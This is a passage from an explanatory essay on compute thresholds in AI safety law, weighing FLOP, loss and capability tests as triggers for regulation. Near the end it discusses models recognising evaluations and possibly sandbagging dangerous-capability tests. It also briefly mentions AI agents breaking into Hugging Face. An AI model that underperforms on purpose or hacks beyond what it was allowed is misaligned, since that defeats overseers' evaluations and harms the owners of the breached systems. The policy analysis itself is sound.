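David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected instead that the draft would cover too many companies. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

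He is right if we count only the cost of compute. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, which many startups can afford, while a run of 10^27 FLOP costs over $1 billion.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Sacks directly, but the framework behind the draft contains an answer, since compute isn't its only condition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise says the rules should apply "only" to developers that also pass the revenue or spending threshold. A startup with $100 million in AI revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. If the bill keeps those conditions, it won't burden small startups.

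Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. As chips get cheaper, almost every serious developer will pass 10^25 FLOP, and revenue and spending will almost entirely determine whom the law covers. A growing company could then be subject to rules meant for frontier developers even though its models were well behind the frontier. A higher compute threshold would delay this. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a rival federal proposal with thresholds of roughly 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. But as training methods improve, a higher compute threshold would also miss more of the models that are dangerous despite using modest compute, which was Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

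## What have company leaders said about compute as a measure of risk, and does the evidence bear them out?

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have described compute as an easy but rough measure of risk, and the evidence mostly supports them. Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, because better methods keep lowering the amount needed to reach a given level of ability. It works better for identifying which developers are worth examining.

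### Altman's testimony in 2023

When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a U.S. Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define the systems it regulates. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman answered that a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though he wasn't sure it was the best. He said the threshold would have to change, and might come down "as we discover more efficient algorithms". He preferred a list of capabilities that would bring a model into a licensing regime, which he thought would be harder to do but more accurate.

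When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create new biological agents. OpenAI's framework still tracks biological capability, but persuasion isn't one of its three tracked categories.

Altman was answering a question about scope. He wanted to decide which models need a licence by their capability, which went further than Anthropic's 2024 letters, where scope depended on compute and cost. He also wanted to leave startups, researchers and open-source developers alone, but a capability threshold makes that harder. A startup can't know whether its model is over the threshold until someone pays to test it. Under a compute threshold, it only has to check its own training records.

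Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit disagreed in 2026 about using compute as a measure of risk. Both have worked at OpenAI, but they were speaking for themselves. Achiam criticised SB 1047's FLOP standard, while Shavit defended FLOP limits because they protect smaller models. Shavit's defence works even if compute is only loosely related to danger, as long as most small models are harmless.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

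Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted SB 1047's compute threshold in August 2024. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still treated compute as a good general predictor. He wrote that more than a decade of evidence supported scaling laws, which predict that general ability rises with computing power. He also proposed mandatory outside testing for models "above a threshold of compute".

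On 4 December 2026 another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the pace of progress less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He still regarded compute as an important basis for AI development, but wanted rules to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

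McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports him clarifying that the totals include the training done after the main run. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish's word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses many of the next strongest. That is a serious gap, but it doesn't mean that a model trained with little compute can match the strongest ones.

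Anthropic had said something similar in early 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison posted Mollick's note on his blog. Later models may well have been much bigger, but most of the 2026 models still didn't reach 10^26 FLOP.

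McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. He also said that Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That belief is flattering to Anthropic, which can't check it without seeing its competitors' figures. But Anthropic is unlikely to have volunteered that the existing threshold misses most of its models if it wanted lighter rules for itself.

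SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it trains one model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure doesn't imply that Anthropic is exempt. McCandlish said the FLOP threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents unregulated. California said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But a reporting threshold can depend on the harm done as well as on the model, so the FLOP figure may not be the whole explanation. The state can revisit that figure in a yearly review of the law's definitions, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out. The review is meant to keep the definitions aimed at developers who are "themselves at the frontier".

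### How better methods weaken a fixed threshold

Amodei's confidence in scaling laws and McCandlish's doubts about compute are compatible. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds compute and keeps the same methods, but methods improve. Suppose they become 3 times as efficient every year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in mid-2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25, a ninth as much, in mid-2026. To catch an equally capable model then, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by the same factor, which is close to the tenfold cut that Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

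DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is an early example of how much efficiency can matter. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, so that is the number to put into the standard formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute for DeepSeek's model was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading closed models of the time. The EU could have designated such a model individually, but the model's compute wouldn't have prompted it to do so.

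Whether this matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because its capabilities are ahead of everyone else's defences, a regulator mainly needs to watch the newest and largest models, and a compute threshold will cover many of them. But if a novice needs a fixed amount of help to make a pathogen, every model that can give that help is dangerous, including cheaper ones that arrive later. A compute threshold is much more likely to catch the first such model than the ones that follow.

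Other developers can match the leading models quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in cyber capabilities, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI didn't compare the models by compute, so we can't infer how much compute Z.ai saved. But the result suggests that a regulator who catches the first model with a dangerous cyber capability has only about half a year before people can download an equivalent.

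### Gains that a FLOP count barely registers

Distillation can make a small model's compute total an even poorer guide to its capability. Suppose a 500-billion-parameter model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and its developer uses it to write a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. At about 2 operations per parameter for each token, writing the text takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP. If training the smaller model takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its total under the EU's rules is 4 × 10^24, well below the 10^25 threshold. The 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model doesn't count. The smaller model won't necessarily be as capable as the large one, but it may be far more capable than one would expect from its total.

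The EU's rules count both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and later training toward total compute. But a FLOP used in later training, which often includes reinforcement learning, may add much more ability than one used in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica doesn't say how much compute o3's extra training used, so we can't work out how much more ability each FLOP added.

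Compute used to run a model doesn't count towards its training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were largely based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. A 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP, and working through 5 million tokens on a hard problem takes about 10^18, or ten thousand times as much. The model may solve problems with 5 million tokens that it would fail with 500, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

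These gains support the companies' choice not to tie safeguards to FLOP. A developer can add new skills to a model, or a user can let it run longer before answering, with almost no change in the model's total compute.

### Should companies limit loss instead?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that takes better methods into account. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both are better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that developers should use the measure to compare models and "inform shared safety standards". It also quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure that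 perplexity was exactly right for this but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seemed to be driving so much of the acceleration in AI research.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This doesn't prove that better algorithms caused the change, since larger training runs also reduce loss.

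Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would be an unusual safeguard rule, because a company might have to stop at a limit even if its tests had found no dangerous capability.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Kaplan also said in the reply that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. GPT-4o and o3 illustrate the first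 objection, because a limit on loss would have treated them almost identically.

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to slow development at the right moments, but neither has proposed using raw FLOP to decide when. Kaplan's objection to loss is much like critics' objection to compute. Using any single number from training as the trigger gives developers a reason to improve their models in ways that don't change it.

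### Compute as a first filter

Academics were already debating compute thresholds in detail in 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether there is any amount of compute at which a model's risk changes. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was so uncertain, and changing so fast, that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed that compute is a crude measure and shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs. But they defended it as a first filter that regulators can use to decide which models to examine more closely with evaluations and risk assessments.

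Hooker's argument is very strong against a safeguard rule based on compute, but weaker against using compute as a filter. A filter can be useful even if many of the models it flags are harmless, because later tests will identify those models. The number of dangerous models it misses matters more, and on that point Hooker's case looks stronger after McCandlish's disclosure than it did in 2024.

The main alternative to compute thresholds is to make many more developers prove that their models are safe. Soon after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called the thresholds "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation". Compute is also known early and hard to dispute. A regulator with access to a developer's records can check how many chips ran and for how long. Without a legal duty to report, though, outsiders have to rely on statements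 like McCandlish's.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that don't need attention. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them will be well behind the leading models, but raising the threshold to exclude them would also exclude more of the efficient models.

In its 2025 comments to California's working group, LawAI recommended that a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers. Anthropic's 2026 proposal provides for such reviews, but its revenue and spending conditions still leave out a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

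### Where capability tests fall short

Capability tests measure danger much more directly than compute does, but they can easily miss it. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the British government's AI safety institute probably had only shallow access to the model when testing it before release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Testers with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users later find, because users have much more time and can try techniques invented after the tests.

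The compute a model uses when it is run makes this problem worse. If a model needs 5 million tokens of reasoning to plan an attack and the testers allow it 50,000, they will record that the model failed. A company that bases its safeguards on capability therefore has to guess how much compute a determined attacker would use.

The model may also realise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations examine a model's behaviour rather than its skill, and a model that considers it might be in a test doesn't necessarily act on that. But a model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could deliberately do badly, and its score might look the same as that of a model without those skills.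 Compute doesn't have this weakness, because a model's behaviour during a test can't change how many operations its training took.

Under all three policies, each company decides whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, and it loses money if it has to delay the release. The thresholds are ambiguous enough that even an honest company could lean towards the answer that avoids a delay, whereas a FLOP count leaves much less room for this.

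In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that the models be tested by either a government agency or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government. By November, he was also calling for a law that provides for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators should make it harder for a company to overlook or play down a worrying result. But unless a law gives someone else the power to decide, the company still makes the final judgement about its own model.
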